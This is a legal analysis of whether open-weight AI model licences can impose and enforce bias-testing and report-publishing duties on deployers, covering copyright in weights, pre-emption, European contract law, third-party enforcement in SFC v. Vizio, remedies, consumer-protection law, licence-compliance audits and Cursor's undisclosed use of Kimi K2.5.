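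On balance, Henderson and Lemley are more persuasive about general-purpose models trained on most of the internet. The case for copyright gets stronger as people make more detailed choices. A small model fine-tuned on examples its developer wrote and arranged by hand would be a better test case, although the algorithm would still have set the weights. Until a court decides, a developer should not rely on a licence that works only if copyright protects the weights.

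### Why the rulings on song lyrics and photographs do not settle it

Recent European court rulings on copyright and model weights appear to conflict. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The judge reasoned that the model does not store or reproduce any copyright works, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Smackdown by a German Court Hints at What's Next*. The case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026).

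In the same month, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion, ruling for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. Norton Rose Fulbright explains in *A landmark decision in Munich* that storing lyrics as statistical patterns did not protect OpenAI when its model could reproduce substantial parts of them. On 31 July 2026 the court ruled for GEMA again, against the music generator Suno. It held that works memorised in a model on German servers are infringing copies, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. The OpenAI case was under appeal in August, according to Simmons & Simmons's *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

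These cases concern whether the weights contain somebody else's work. To enforce a licence, a developer has to show that the weights are a work of its own, which is a separate question. A photocopy of a novel contains a protected work, but the person who made it owns no copyright in it. A diary that copies nobody may belong entirely to its author. *Getty* could therefore be right even if Stability AI owns no copyright in its weights, and the *GEMA* rulings could be right even if OpenAI owns a copyright in its own.

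*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* makes a similar distinction. If the weights are a compressed version of the training data, copyright in that data may extend to the weights. But a new work based on older ones has its own copyright only if it is original, which again raises the question of authorship. US law is uncertain even on the point that the European courts decided. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that the US Copyright Act does not say whether weights are a copy of the works used to train them.

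A developer would also be reluctant to use the *GEMA* reasoning to support its own claim. It could deliberately train a model to memorise texts it owns, then argue that anyone who copies the weights copies those texts. But, as Henderson and Lemley point out, it would then be telling a court that models store the works they are trained on, which is what authors and musicians say when they sue AI companies.

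### When copyright law overrides a contract

If the developer has no copyright, or the testing duty is only a covenant, the developer must sue for breach of contract. In the US, contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law can displace, or "pre-empt", a state-law claim that protects equivalent rights. The deployer could therefore agree to the clause, break it and still have a defence.

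The Copyright Act expressly pre-empts state-law rights that are "equivalent" to a copyright owner's exclusive rights. To decide whether a state-law claim is equivalent, most courts check whether the claimant must prove an extra element that a copyright claim would not require and that makes the claim different in kind. These courts disagree about whether the existence of an agreement is enough.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for enforcing contracts. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on disc, with terms inside the box that barred commercial use. Zeidenberg bought it and offered the listings online. The Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, because copyright restricts everyone while a contract restricts only those who agree to it. Many courts follow this approach, and the illustrative clause would almost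 certainly survive express pre-emption under it.

*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) reached the opposite result. Genius ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics, and its terms forbade visitors to copy them. It accused Google of obtaining the transcriptions through another company and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that copyright law pre-empted the claim because Genius was in effect using a contract to control copying. Henderson and Lemley think the Sixth Circuit, and perhaps the Ninth, also reject *ProCD*. The Ninth covers California, so developers there, including several of the largest, face uncertainty in their home courts.

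A developer can't avoid pre-emption by pointing out that the weights have no copyright. Courts have often held that copyright law bars state claims over a wider area than it protects. Otherwise, a company could use a contract to recreate the control that Congress decided not to grant. The Eleventh Circuit has taken a narrower view, at least for ideas, in a decision that Henderson and Lemley hope other courts will ignore.

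### Why a promise to test differs from a promise not to copy

The testing duty should be more likely than Genius's terms to survive a copyright preemption defence, even in New York. Genius complained that Google had copied something, whereas a developer enforcing the illustrative clause would complain that the firm had failed to run a test or publish a report, and might not object to the firm's copying at all. Copyright lets an author forbid copying but not make a reader write a review, so a contract that requires a review creates a different kind of right. In *SFC v. Vizio* (2022), a federal court reasoned similarly about an open-source licence's promise to supply source code.

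Courts that otherwise readily find pre-emption, including the Second and Sixth Circuits, have allowed claims based on a promise to pay for using an idea. A promise to test, like a promise to pay, is something the user gives in return for access. Testing is a less familiar thing to promise than money, but it is at least as far removed from copying.

Henderson and Lemley reach a similar but more cautious conclusion about "responsible use" terms. They expect bans on competing with the developer to fare worst, and bans on harmful uses to fare better because they protect interests such as privacy and public safety. A duty to test a hiring tool for bias serves that kind of interest and leaves the firm free to use the model for any lawful purpose once it has published the results.

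The remedy may weaken this argument. Under paragraph 8 of the illustrative clause, a firm that stays in breach may not use the model in the tool. A developer that asks a court to enforce that ban is seeking the power to exclude the firm from using the weights, which looks much more like copyright. If a court were willing to order the firm to publish the missing report instead, that order would be easier to defend as an ordinary contract remedy.

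A second form of pre-emption is the bigger threat. It applies when a state-law claim obstructs the purposes of copyright law, even if it is not equivalent to a copyright claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that collected and sold X users' public posts. Judge Alsup, of the federal trial court in northern California, held that X was using its terms to build a private copyright system. The terms would have let X exclude people from posts it did not own, overridden their right to make fair use of those posts, and taken information out of the public domain.

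A licence attached to weights that nobody owns has some of the same features. The developer imposes a standard form on everyone who downloads the model, and Judge Alsup expressly contrasted such mass terms with contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties. Henderson and Lemley warn that even responsible-use terms may face strong challenges if other courts adopt his reasoning. But Alsup also said that state privacy laws should survive because they pursue aims outside copyright, and testing for discrimination fits that exception fairly well. Such testing also adds to public information, which X was trying to restrict.

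The duty to hand over records, in paragraph 4 of the illustrative clause, is harder to defend because a developer that also sells hiring software could use the records to study a competitor's weaknesses. Courts are suspicious of licence terms that suppress competition. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, an appeals court refused to enforce a company's copyright because its licence barred customers from competing for 99 years. Sending the records to an independent reviewer instead would largely remove the problem.

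Developers also have a reason to avoid testing their terms in court. Many of them trained their models on data from websites whose terms forbade it. A developer that persuades a court to enforce online terms strictly may strengthen the website owners' claims against it. If it loses, the ruling may weaken online terms in general, including its own.

### What changes in Europe

European courts start from different rules. In France's best-known open-source licence case, which took more than a decade, the small software company Entr'Ouvert sued the telecoms company Orange for breaking version 2 of the GPL. Orange had used Lasso, Entr'Ouvert's identity-management program, in a system for a French government website. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that Entr'Ouvert could sue only for breach of contract. French law generally stops someone who has a contract claim from bringing a claim for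 a civil wrong over the same facts, and the court classed copyright infringement as a civil wrong.

France's highest civil court overturned that decision in October 2022. It relied on a 2019 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, *IT Development v. Free Mobile*, which held that copyright owners must have the protections of EU intellectual property law even when the infringer is their licensee. The Paris court reheard the case and in February 2024 found Orange liable for infringement. A licensor in France can therefore use copyright remedies against a licensee without first showing, as a US licensor must, that the breached term was a condition of the licence rather than a covenant.

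The French result is of limited help to a developer. *IT Development* concerned a customer accused of modifying software in ways its licence did not allow, so the breach involved one of the owner's exclusive rights. Failing to supply a test report after private use may not involve any of those rights. Entr'Ouvert also had an undisputed kind of copyright, in code that people had written, whereas the ownership of weights is as doubtful in Europe as in the US. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* notes that weights are numbers, not code in a programming language, and that no programmer controls their values. The EU also has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but it covers collections of items that are individually accessible and useful, and a single weight means almost nothing alone.

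If only contract remains, a European developer may be better off than an American one. Hansen, Xu and Samberg complain in *Contractual Override* that the US lacks clear statutes to stop contracts from taking away users' rights under copyright law, so courts must rely largely on doctrines such as pre-emption. EU law makes particular user rights immune from contract but leaves contracts more freedom outside those rights. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a case about a website's terms against extracting flight data, the EU Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the database right protected the data, EU database law did not stop Ryanair from restricting its use by contract. By the same logic, a developer could attach a testing duty to weights that it does not own, although national contract law would still apply.

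That national law includes controls on unfair standard terms. The EU's main directive protects only consumers, so it might help a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model but not a software firm. Some countries also protect businesses. French law can strike out a non-negotiable term in a standard-form contract if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, and German courts review standard terms between businesses too. A German court may disregard a term that is so unusual that the other side would not expect it, or one that disadvantages them unreasonably.

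Open-source licences have survived this review. In 2004 the Munich Regional Court enforced the GPL against Sitecom, which had distributed software for its routers without following the licence. The court accepted that violators lose their rights, partly because they can regain them by complying. Paragraph 8 works similarly. The duty to test and publish is more vulnerable, especially when a shopkeeper downloads a free model and the small print requires an annual bias audit. A developer could reduce the risk by stating the duty prominently on the download page and asking less of small users.

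German courts also generally refuse to narrow an unfair term to make it reasonable. If a single sentence required the shopkeeper to test, keep records and publish, and the publication duty was unfair, the whole sentence could be unenforceable. A developer that expects German users should therefore put each duty in a separate term that makes sense without the others.

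## Who can enforce the duty and what a court can order

Suppose the software firm agrees to the illustrative clause, sells its ranking tool to employers and never publishes a test report. The developer can sue because it is a party to the contract, but it may have suffered no loss from the missing report. An applicant whom the tool ranked last has far more use for the report but is not a party, and courts generally let only parties enforce a contract.

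The employer could insist on seeing a current report before it pays for the tool. It may prefer not to, since rejected applicants could use a bad report against the employer as well as the firm.

The law makes an exception for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders who may enforce a contract because the parties meant it to benefit them. A California lawsuit about smart TVs is the closest test of whether this exception can support a duty to disclose.

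### A television buyer asks for source code

In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit, bought a Vizio television that runs on Linux and other open-source programs. Many of these come under version 2 of the GPL, which lets a company distribute a program in machine-readable form "provided that" it also includes either the complete source code, the version programmers read and edit, or a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply that code to any third party. The Conservancy wanted the code to build a more customisable system that did not track what people watched. PPC Land's *The Vizio open-source trial that could shake the smart TV ad industry* counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply the code.

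The Conservancy sued in October 2021 as a buyer of the television, because it did not own the copyright. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier US cases over these licences, according to DLA Piper (2024). The Conservancy sought specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised. It asked for no money, according to its *Current Status of Vizio Case*. An applicant who demanded a test report would be in much the same position.

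Vizio first argued that copyright law pre-empted the claim. A federal judge disagreed and returned the case to state court. The Orange County Superior Court reached the same conclusion in its December *Minute Order* (2023). It treated the promise to supply source code as the extra element that took the claim outside copyright, following two earlier decisions about the same duty, *Versata* (2014) and *Artifex* (2017).

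California courts use a three-part test from *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019) to decide whether an outsider can enforce such a promise. The outsider must benefit from the contract, a motivating purpose of the parties must be to provide that benefit, and letting the outsider sue must fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the third part, arguing that the copyright holders could sue for themselves and that letting buyers sue could lead to tens of thousands of lawsuits.

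The court replied that copyright holders had no economic incentive to sue, because they would bear the costs "with no real benefit themselves". It drew on an old New York case, *Seaver v. Ransom*, in which a man promised his wife that he would leave money to her niece and then broke the promise. After the wife died, her estate could have sued, but it would have paid for a lawsuit that benefited only the niece. The niece therefore needed a right to sue. This reasoning fits the missing test report fairly well, with the developer in the estate's position and the applicant in the niece's.

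However, the court left for trial whether the Conservancy was a beneficiary, and the evidence soon looked less favourable to it. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, had written in an online FAQ that only copyright holders could enforce the licence, and the Conservancy's own president had said much the same in 2012. The Orange County Superior Court excluded the FAQ in 2023, but in its *Minute Order* (March 2024) it accepted such statements as evidence of what an ordinary licensee would expect. The foundation's executive director later said that outsiders should be able to sue, but the court said in its *Tentative Rulings* (December 2025) that this did not remove the conflict with the earlier statements.

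The Conservancy argued in a March 2024 motion that Vizio owed it the source code. That motion also failed, because the GPL lets companies make a written offer instead of supplying the code, and the Conservancy had not shown that Vizio failed to make one. The court did permanently reject Vizio's pre-emption defence.

### The rulings since December 2025

A menu on the television offered source code on request, for a fee covering the cost, and in April 2023 the Conservancy's systems administrator asked for it in a live chat with Vizio. The Conservancy also argued that this exchange created a direct contract between them, so it did not need to be a beneficiary of anyone else's contract. Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy was changing its whole theory shortly before trial.

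On 4 December 2025 the judge provisionally accepted the direct-contract argument. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) notes that such rulings only tell the lawyers which way a judge is leaning before a hearing. In February 2026 the judge sent both arguments to trial. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), the court found that the parties still disputed who had asked for the code and when, and what the licence was intended to do.

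Vizio had meanwhile won a ruling on how much it would have to disclose. The GPL defines source code to include the "scripts used to control compilation and installation" of a program. Vizio asked the court to rule that this did not require it to help people reinstall modified software on the television and keep the television working. The Orange County Superior Court agreed in its *Minute Order* (2025), dated 23 December. It said Vizio had to make the code available for people to change and use elsewhere, but that the licence's drafters could easily have asked for more if they had wanted it. Version 3 of the GPL does require installation information, as Baker Botts notes. The Conservancy replied that it had never claimed the television must keep working, and called the ruling irrelevant.

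*Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) reports that the court postponed the trial, which was due to start on 12 January 2026, because an older case needed the time. The next date was 10 August, but the trial does not appear to have begun then either. In early December 2026, Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial date of "late 2026", on a page marked as last updated on 27 February 2026. There was no public report of a verdict.

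### What carries over to test reports

The pre-emption ruling is the most useful part of the case for a developer, because a promise to publish test results is, like the promise in that case, a promise to disclose. Other courts need not follow a trial court's decision, but this one is consistent with several others. The ruling also limits the remedies. Tidelift's *Vizio lawsuit part 2* notes that the Conservancy had to give up copyright's financial penalties to keep its claim from being treated as a copyright claim.

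The direct-contract argument might also help applicants. If the software firm's website offers its latest bias report to anyone who asks, an applicant could accept the offer and sue if the firm doesn't send the report. But Vizio had asked for a small fee, which makes its offer look like an exchange. A firm that promised a free report could argue that it had only offered a gift, and US contract law does not usually enforce promises of gifts.

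An order to disclose source code is much simpler than an order to disclose an evaluation. Vizio's programmers needed source code to build the software, so the code must have existed somewhere, and an expert can check whether a copy is complete by trying to build the program from it. But the software firm may never have tested its tool, so it may have no report to hand over. The court would then have to order the firm to create one, and might have to decide whether 200 test résumés were enough or whether the firm had chosen easy ones.

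Delay also matters more for evaluation disclosure than for source code. A buyer can still use the source code of a television from 2018, though it is less useful now than it was then. The Conservancy has waited more than five years for a trial, and a ranking tool might go through a dozen versions in that time. Testing the current version would reveal little about the one that rejected an applicant five years ago. The firm may no longer be able to run the old version, especially if it used someone else's model through an API.

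The rulings against the Conservancy also suggest how to draft a testing duty. The court did not read a reinstallation duty into the GPL, so a court would probably not read a duty to compare men and women into a promise to "publish results". Paragraph 3 of the illustrative clause therefore lists the required comparisons. A developer should also not let the firm choose between publishing a report and supplying it on request, because a claimant might then have to prove that the firm had done neither.

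### A sentence that would let applicants sue

The illustrative clause does not say whether applicants can enforce it. The firm would argue that they cannot, and *Goonewardene* would help it. In that case an employee sued the payroll company that her employer had hired, and the California Supreme Court refused to let her enforce the contract between them, partly because the employer was able to sue. The software firm could say the same about the developer. One more paragraph would largely settle the question:

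> 9. Anyone whom the tool has scored, ranked or filtered in the past two years is an intended beneficiary of paragraphs 2, 3 and 5. After giving the Supplier 30 days' written notice, they may ask a court to order the Supplier to run a missing test or publish a missing report. They may not claim damages under this licence.

The words "may ask a court" matter most, because a firm that has agreed to them can hardly say that an applicant's lawsuit defeats its reasonable expectations. The developer must not contradict them elsewhere. An FAQ telling applicants that only the developer can enforce the licence, for example, would recreate the Conservancy's problem. Similar wording should work in England, where the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets outsiders enforce a term if the contract says they may and identifies them by name, class or description.

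Paragraph 9 leaves out the duty to hand over the full testing record, which may contain other people's data. The paragraph also depends on a valid contract, so an applicant has nothing to enforce if the firm never agreed to the licence.

Applicants might rarely use the right. Many would not know which company's tool had ranked them, so the clause should also make employers name the company. Few people would pay a lawyer to obtain a report that could not get them the job. The licence could make the firm pay the legal costs of an applicant who wins, but California law generally applies such terms to both sides, so an applicant who lost could have to pay the firm's costs. If the licence sends disputes to private arbitration, an applicant who relies on it may have to arbitrate as well.

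A developer has several reasons to refuse paragraph 9. Tidelift distinguishes between how serious a legal problem would be and how likely it is. Letting outsiders sue leaves the duty unchanged but makes a lawsuit over a breach much more likely, and cautious firms may choose a model whose licence carries less risk. The developer would also lose some control over its own contract. For example, it might want to give a good customer an extra six months, but an applicant could sue during that time. A lawsuit could also force the developer to produce its own emails and test results as evidence, even though nobody had sued it.

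A compromise would be to give the right to enforce the duty to one independent organisation with a reason to use it, such as a nonprofit that works on employment discrimination. The firm would face one possible claimant instead of thousands, and the organisation could learn to tell a weak test from a good one. However, the organisation would need funding, and applicants would have to trust it to choose the right cases.

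### Damages and agreed sums

Contract damages are meant to put the claimant in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. A developer that wanted a report purely for the public's benefit loses almost no money when it doesn't get one, so a court would probably award it nominal damages, a token sum. The developer could claim for damage to its reputation if the tool caused a scandal, but it would have to prove that publishing a report would have prevented it.

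An applicant would also struggle to recover damages, even if paragraph 9 didn't ban them. Suppose the tool wrongly ranked someone last for a job paying $60,000. To recover the lost salary, the applicant would have to show that the employer would have read the report, stopped using the tool and then chosen this applicant over everyone else. A discrimination claim would usually be a better way to seek compensation, because it concerns the rejection itself. The developer normally cannot claim the money the employer saved by skipping the test, say $30,000, because contract law generally compensates for losses and takes away gains only in exceptional cases.

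The licence could avoid these problems of proof by fixing a sum in advance, for example $1,000 for each day a report is late. But courts will not enforce an agreed sum that amounts to a penalty. In California, an agreed sum in a contract between businesses is valid unless the party who broke the contract shows that the sum was unreasonable when the parties made the contract. In *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the state's supreme court explained that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the harm the parties could have anticipated. The developer could anticipate almost no harm to itself from a late report, so the deployer could challenge any sum large enough to worry it.

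Presenting the charge as a lost discount may not stop a court from treating it as a penalty. The lender in *Ridgley* charged borrowers six months' interest for repaying early, but agreed to waive this if they had made every payment on time. The court looked at how the term worked in practice and treated it as a penalty for late payment. A court could take the same view of a $50,000 licence fee that the licensor waives when the firm publishes its report.

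It is safer to base the sum on the cost of getting the missing information. The licence could let the developer hire an independent tester if a report is 30 days late, and require the firm to give the tester access and pay the reasonable cost up to a stated limit. The developer then has a real expense to recover, and the public gets a report. But a developer with little interest in the results might never use this power, so the licence could also give the same power to the independent organisation.

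English law is more favourable to a developer with a good reason for the duty but no financial loss. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver overstayed the two-hour limit in a free car park by almost an hour and challenged the £85 charge. The company had lost nothing, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and £85 was not out of all proportion to it. A developer could claim a legitimate interest in knowing that its model does not discriminate against job applicants. It would still have to choose a proportionate sum, and $1,000 a day might be too much for a shopkeeper.

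### Ordering a test or ending the licence

Specific performance is the best remedy for a missing report because the court orders the deployer to produce it. Courts usually grant this remedy only when money would not be an adequate substitute, which is easy to show here. Baker Botts expects the Conservancy to struggle to prove financial harm but notes that the court could still order Vizio to supply the code.

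The court must also be able to tell the firm exactly what to do. California law does not allow specific performance of an agreement whose terms are too uncertain, so a court might refuse to order a firm to carry out "appropriate testing". The illustrative clause is more specific because it names the comparisons and the contents of the report. It does not set a minimum number of test résumés, and a developer that expects to go to court should add one.

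Courts are also reluctant to supervise a business for years. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, refused to make a supermarket chain keep an unprofitable shop open until its lease ended. Lord Hoffmann distinguished an order to carry on an activity, which may bring the parties back to court repeatedly, from an order to achieve a result, which a judge can inspect once it is finished. US courts similarly weigh the burden of supervising an order against its benefit.

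On this reasoning, an order to publish a finished report is easy to justify, and an order to run one specified test and publish the results is not much harder. An order to repeat part of the test every month while the tool is on sale looks more like the supermarket case. The licence could reduce the court's work by naming an independent expert to decide whether each test meets paragraph 3. The judge would then only need to order the firm to satisfy the expert, although the parties might still dispute whether the expert had answered the right question.

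Termination is easier for the developer, which can end the licence or suspend API access itself. The developer needs to go to court only if the firm keeps running a downloaded model.

Termination can also leave applicants worse informed. Once the licence ends, the firm could argue that its duty to test ended too, and it would have little reason to examine a tool it no longer sells. The people it has already rejected would never learn how the tool treated them. A developer should state in the licence that the duty to report on any period of use survives termination. Otherwise, a firm that expected embarrassing results could switch to another model and let the developer end the licence.

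For most firms, the threat of termination probably matters more than termination. Replacing the model means fine-tuning and testing a new one, which could cost more than producing the missing report. The threat is weaker against a firm whose product works about as well with several models, and firms will eventually stop believing a developer that never carries it out.

### When the published results are false

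A firm under pressure to publish might invent its results or leave out the bad ones. That would breach the licence, because paragraph 8 protects a poor result only if the firm reports it honestly. The firm could also face claims from people who never saw the licence. For instance, an employer that bought the tool because of a false report could sue for misrepresentation and recover at least some of what it paid.

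Consumer-protection agencies can act without any contract. US federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies this ban to claims about AI. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, of advertising its product as free of gender and racial bias without the evidence to support the claim. The company settled, and the resulting order bars it from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias unless competent and reliable testing supports them.

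A Texas case involved something closer to a published evaluation. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised very low rates of "hallucination", meaning statements the AI made up. The state's attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that when it uses such figures in marketing, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them. A state can therefore challenge a misleading test result even when the customers are large organisations with their own experts.

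A report can create liability even if it doesn't look like an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim over Nike's allegedly false statements about conditions in the factories that made its shoes, including some in letters to universities. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which receives less constitutional protection than political speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. A test report that a software firm publishes for employers would probably count as commercial speech too.

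At that time anyone could bring such a claim in California. Voters changed the law in 2004, and private claimants must now have lost money or property because of the deception. The employer that paid for the tool could meet this requirement, but a rejected applicant who bought nothing would struggle to. Applicants would mostly have to rely on the FTC or a state attorney general, who choose their cases and may have more urgent ones.

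These laws punish false statements, so they do not help much when a firm publishes nothing. They may even encourage silence, because a firm that makes no claims about bias cannot make a false one. The licence requires the firm to publish, and consumer law gives it a reason to do so truthfully.

A developer could use the same laws against a firm that skips the test. The licence could require the firm to state on its website that it has tested the current version of the tool as the licence requires. If the firm had not run the test, the statement would be false and a public authority could act on it, regardless of who was a party to the licence. The FTC has brought dozens of similar cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for handling personal data from Europe. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but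 it can seek an order and then heavy penalties if the company breaks it. A firm that left the statement off its website would avoid this risk, but employers and journalists could easily notice it was missing.

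## Whether deployers comply and licensors enforce

There appears to be no study of how often companies obey licence terms requiring safety tests, because hardly any licences contain them. The closest direct evidence concerns New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools. The evidence on licences covers easier duties, such as passing on the terms or displaying a model's name. Licensees often neglect even these, and developers have seldom done more in response than suspend accounts.

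### How one missing clause ends the duty

A flow-down clause passes duties from the developer to the software firm and then to the employer through separate contracts, so the employer owes them to the firm, not the developer. If a recruitment agency buys the tool and runs it for clients, the firm's contract must also require the agency to include the duties in its contracts with those clients.

If the firm's contract requires the agency to check for a current test report but not to pass that duty on, the agency's clients don't have to check, however carefully the developer drafted the original licence. The chance that someone omits the clause also grows with each transfer. If a model changes hands four times and each supplier includes the clause 90% of the time, the duty reaches the last recipient only about 66% of the time.

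A company can also include the clause and then ignore it. The BigScience licence requires anyone who passes on the model to include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own agreements. Mitchell, who examines the licence from a lawyer's point of view in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, points out that this does not oblige them to enforce the restrictions. Under similar wording, the software firm could put a duty to check reports in every contract, learn that an employer had never looked at one, and do nothing. The firm would have good reason not to act, because the employer is a paying customer.

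Mitchell also finds it unclear who else could enforce the restrictions. The clause could mean that only the company passing on the model needs to be able to enforce them, which might leave the original developer with no claim against someone who received the model from that company. Under another clause, recipients must "require" their users to comply. Mitchell sees arguments both ways on whether this means threatening or suing users who don't.

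Mitchell thinks a stronger licence could make downstream developers enforce their terms, let the original developer enforce them indirectly, and give people harmed by misuse the same right. It could also make companies report suspected breaches up the chain. For test results, the reporting duty looks the most useful, because the software firm knows its customers and the developer usually doesn't. The developer can't easily identify those customers from public sources, because the links between AI companies are sparsely documented, according to Cen and colleagues. A duty to enforce is less promising, because someone would have to enforce that duty as well.

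Customers can also miss the licence terms when they rent an open-weight model from a host. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, notes that these customers never receive the folder containing the licence file, and that the host's interface does not normally show the terms. Yuskeselieva argues that the obligations still apply and the customer has to find them, but this is doubtful for a customer that has neither copied the weights nor agreed to the licence. The host could remove the doubt by naming the model and stating its licence conditions in its contract with the customer.

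### What the licence audits measured

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether licence terms survive when people build on a model. They collected data on 1.6 million models and about 365,000 datasets from Hugging Face, then selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for Python files that named one of these models, and analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in use across 136,375 repositories (project folders).

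They then sorted the licences into categories and compared each model's licence with the application's. They classed 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and an application, or 35.5%, as violations. In nearly all of these, the model had a restrictive licence and the application had a permissive one. Most involved "ML licences", a category of licences that are written for AI models and often restrict their use. Only 0.4% of applications using a model with an ML licence had an ML licence themselves.

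These figures do not show that a third of applications broke a licence, although they look bad for flow-down clauses. A typical project on GitHub contains code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The programmer can put that code under the MIT licence while the model keeps its own licence, and the next user gets the model, with its terms, from Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues note that ML licences allow an application's own code to carry another licence if the application includes the model's original terms. Their scanner could detect several licences in one repository, so the 0.4% suggests that few programmers copied the terms, though those who distributed only their own code may not have had to.

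The violation rate also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. On the same links, an earlier research team's table of compatible licences gave a rate of 1.1%, and the European Commission's gave 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues fairly object that these tables miss terms specific to AI licences, but a range from 1.1% to 35.5% still leaves a lot open to interpretation. The researchers also report that 81.5% of repositories using proprietary API services have permissive licences. This does not indicate a breach, because an API contract binds the customer regardless of the licence on the customer's code.

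Including a model's licence doesn't show how a programmer uses the model. A programmer can leave out the licence and never do anything it forbids, or copy it in full and then break it. The audit also traces models into applications but not into fine-tuned versions, where the software firm would have to pass on a testing duty.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models labelled with a permissive licence included the licence text and a copyright notice. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 have few conditions, but people who redistribute the work must include the text and keep the notice. Of 4,077 models labelled with such a licence, 95.8% lacked the full text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Among applications using the models that had both, 5.75% kept the notice.

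Some of these omissions are harmless. A developer that publishes its own model without the licence text has not broken its own licence, though it leaves users unsure of their rights. An application that only downloads a model may not be redistributing it. Copying a text file takes little effort, so effort can't explain the omissions. The website seems to matter more. On GitHub, where programmers customarily add a licence file, 74.2% of applications had both the licence text and a notice. Hugging Face shows a licence label taken from the model's description, and many people seem to provide nothing more. A compulsory field for a test report on Hugging Face might do more for disclosure than another licence clause, although people could enter anything in it.

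A third audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found that ML licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. This is about ten times the 2025 figure, probably because the sample and counting differed rather than because programmers had become more careful. Among 321 applications that used BigCode's StarCoder and had an identifiable licence, 314 did not have an ML licence. BigCode's documentation rule covers people who share the model or a modified version, so many of these programmers may not have had to provide any documentation.

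The team acknowledges that it tracked licence labels, not legal status, and warns rights holders that "a restrictive license is not enforcement". The audits support that warning. They are good evidence that the next programmer to use a model often sees no sign of its terms, but weak evidence of how many people break those terms. Better evidence would require tools for tracking adherence, which McDuff and colleagues have called for.

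### Cursor and the name of its model

A dispute in March 2026 concerned a much simpler disclosure duty than reporting a safety test. Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, but did not mention Kimi in the launch announcement.

Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added term, which the forum user Tepix quoted when the model came out. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the model's name in its user interface. Moonshot had used the same wording for the earlier Kimi K2. The term also covers products built on modified versions, so Cursor would not have been exempt just because, by its own account, about three quarters of the computing behind Composer 2 went into its own training. *Cursor’s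 Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, an article on a minor news site, puts Cursor's revenue at over $2 billion a year. If that is right, Cursor's monthly revenue was about eight times the threshold.

A developer known as Fynn found the connection between Composer 2 and Kimi within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program that recorded it, and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again. Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor admitted the connection the same day, and a co-founder said it had been a mistake not to mention Kimi from the start. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* also reports that Cursor confirmed the connection only after users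 pressed it.

In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot did not say in the statement whether the partnership replaced the display rule, so it is unclear whether Cursor ever broke the licence. There is no sign that anyone sued.

Cursor did become more open about its base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the starting point and thanked the team behind it. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 again in *Composer 2.5 is now live!* when it released the next model. But the standard licence required the name to appear in the user interface, so neither page establishes that Cursor complied. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, the July licence for Kimi K3 has a similar display rule but exempts anyone who uses the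 model through Moonshot's "certified inference partners".

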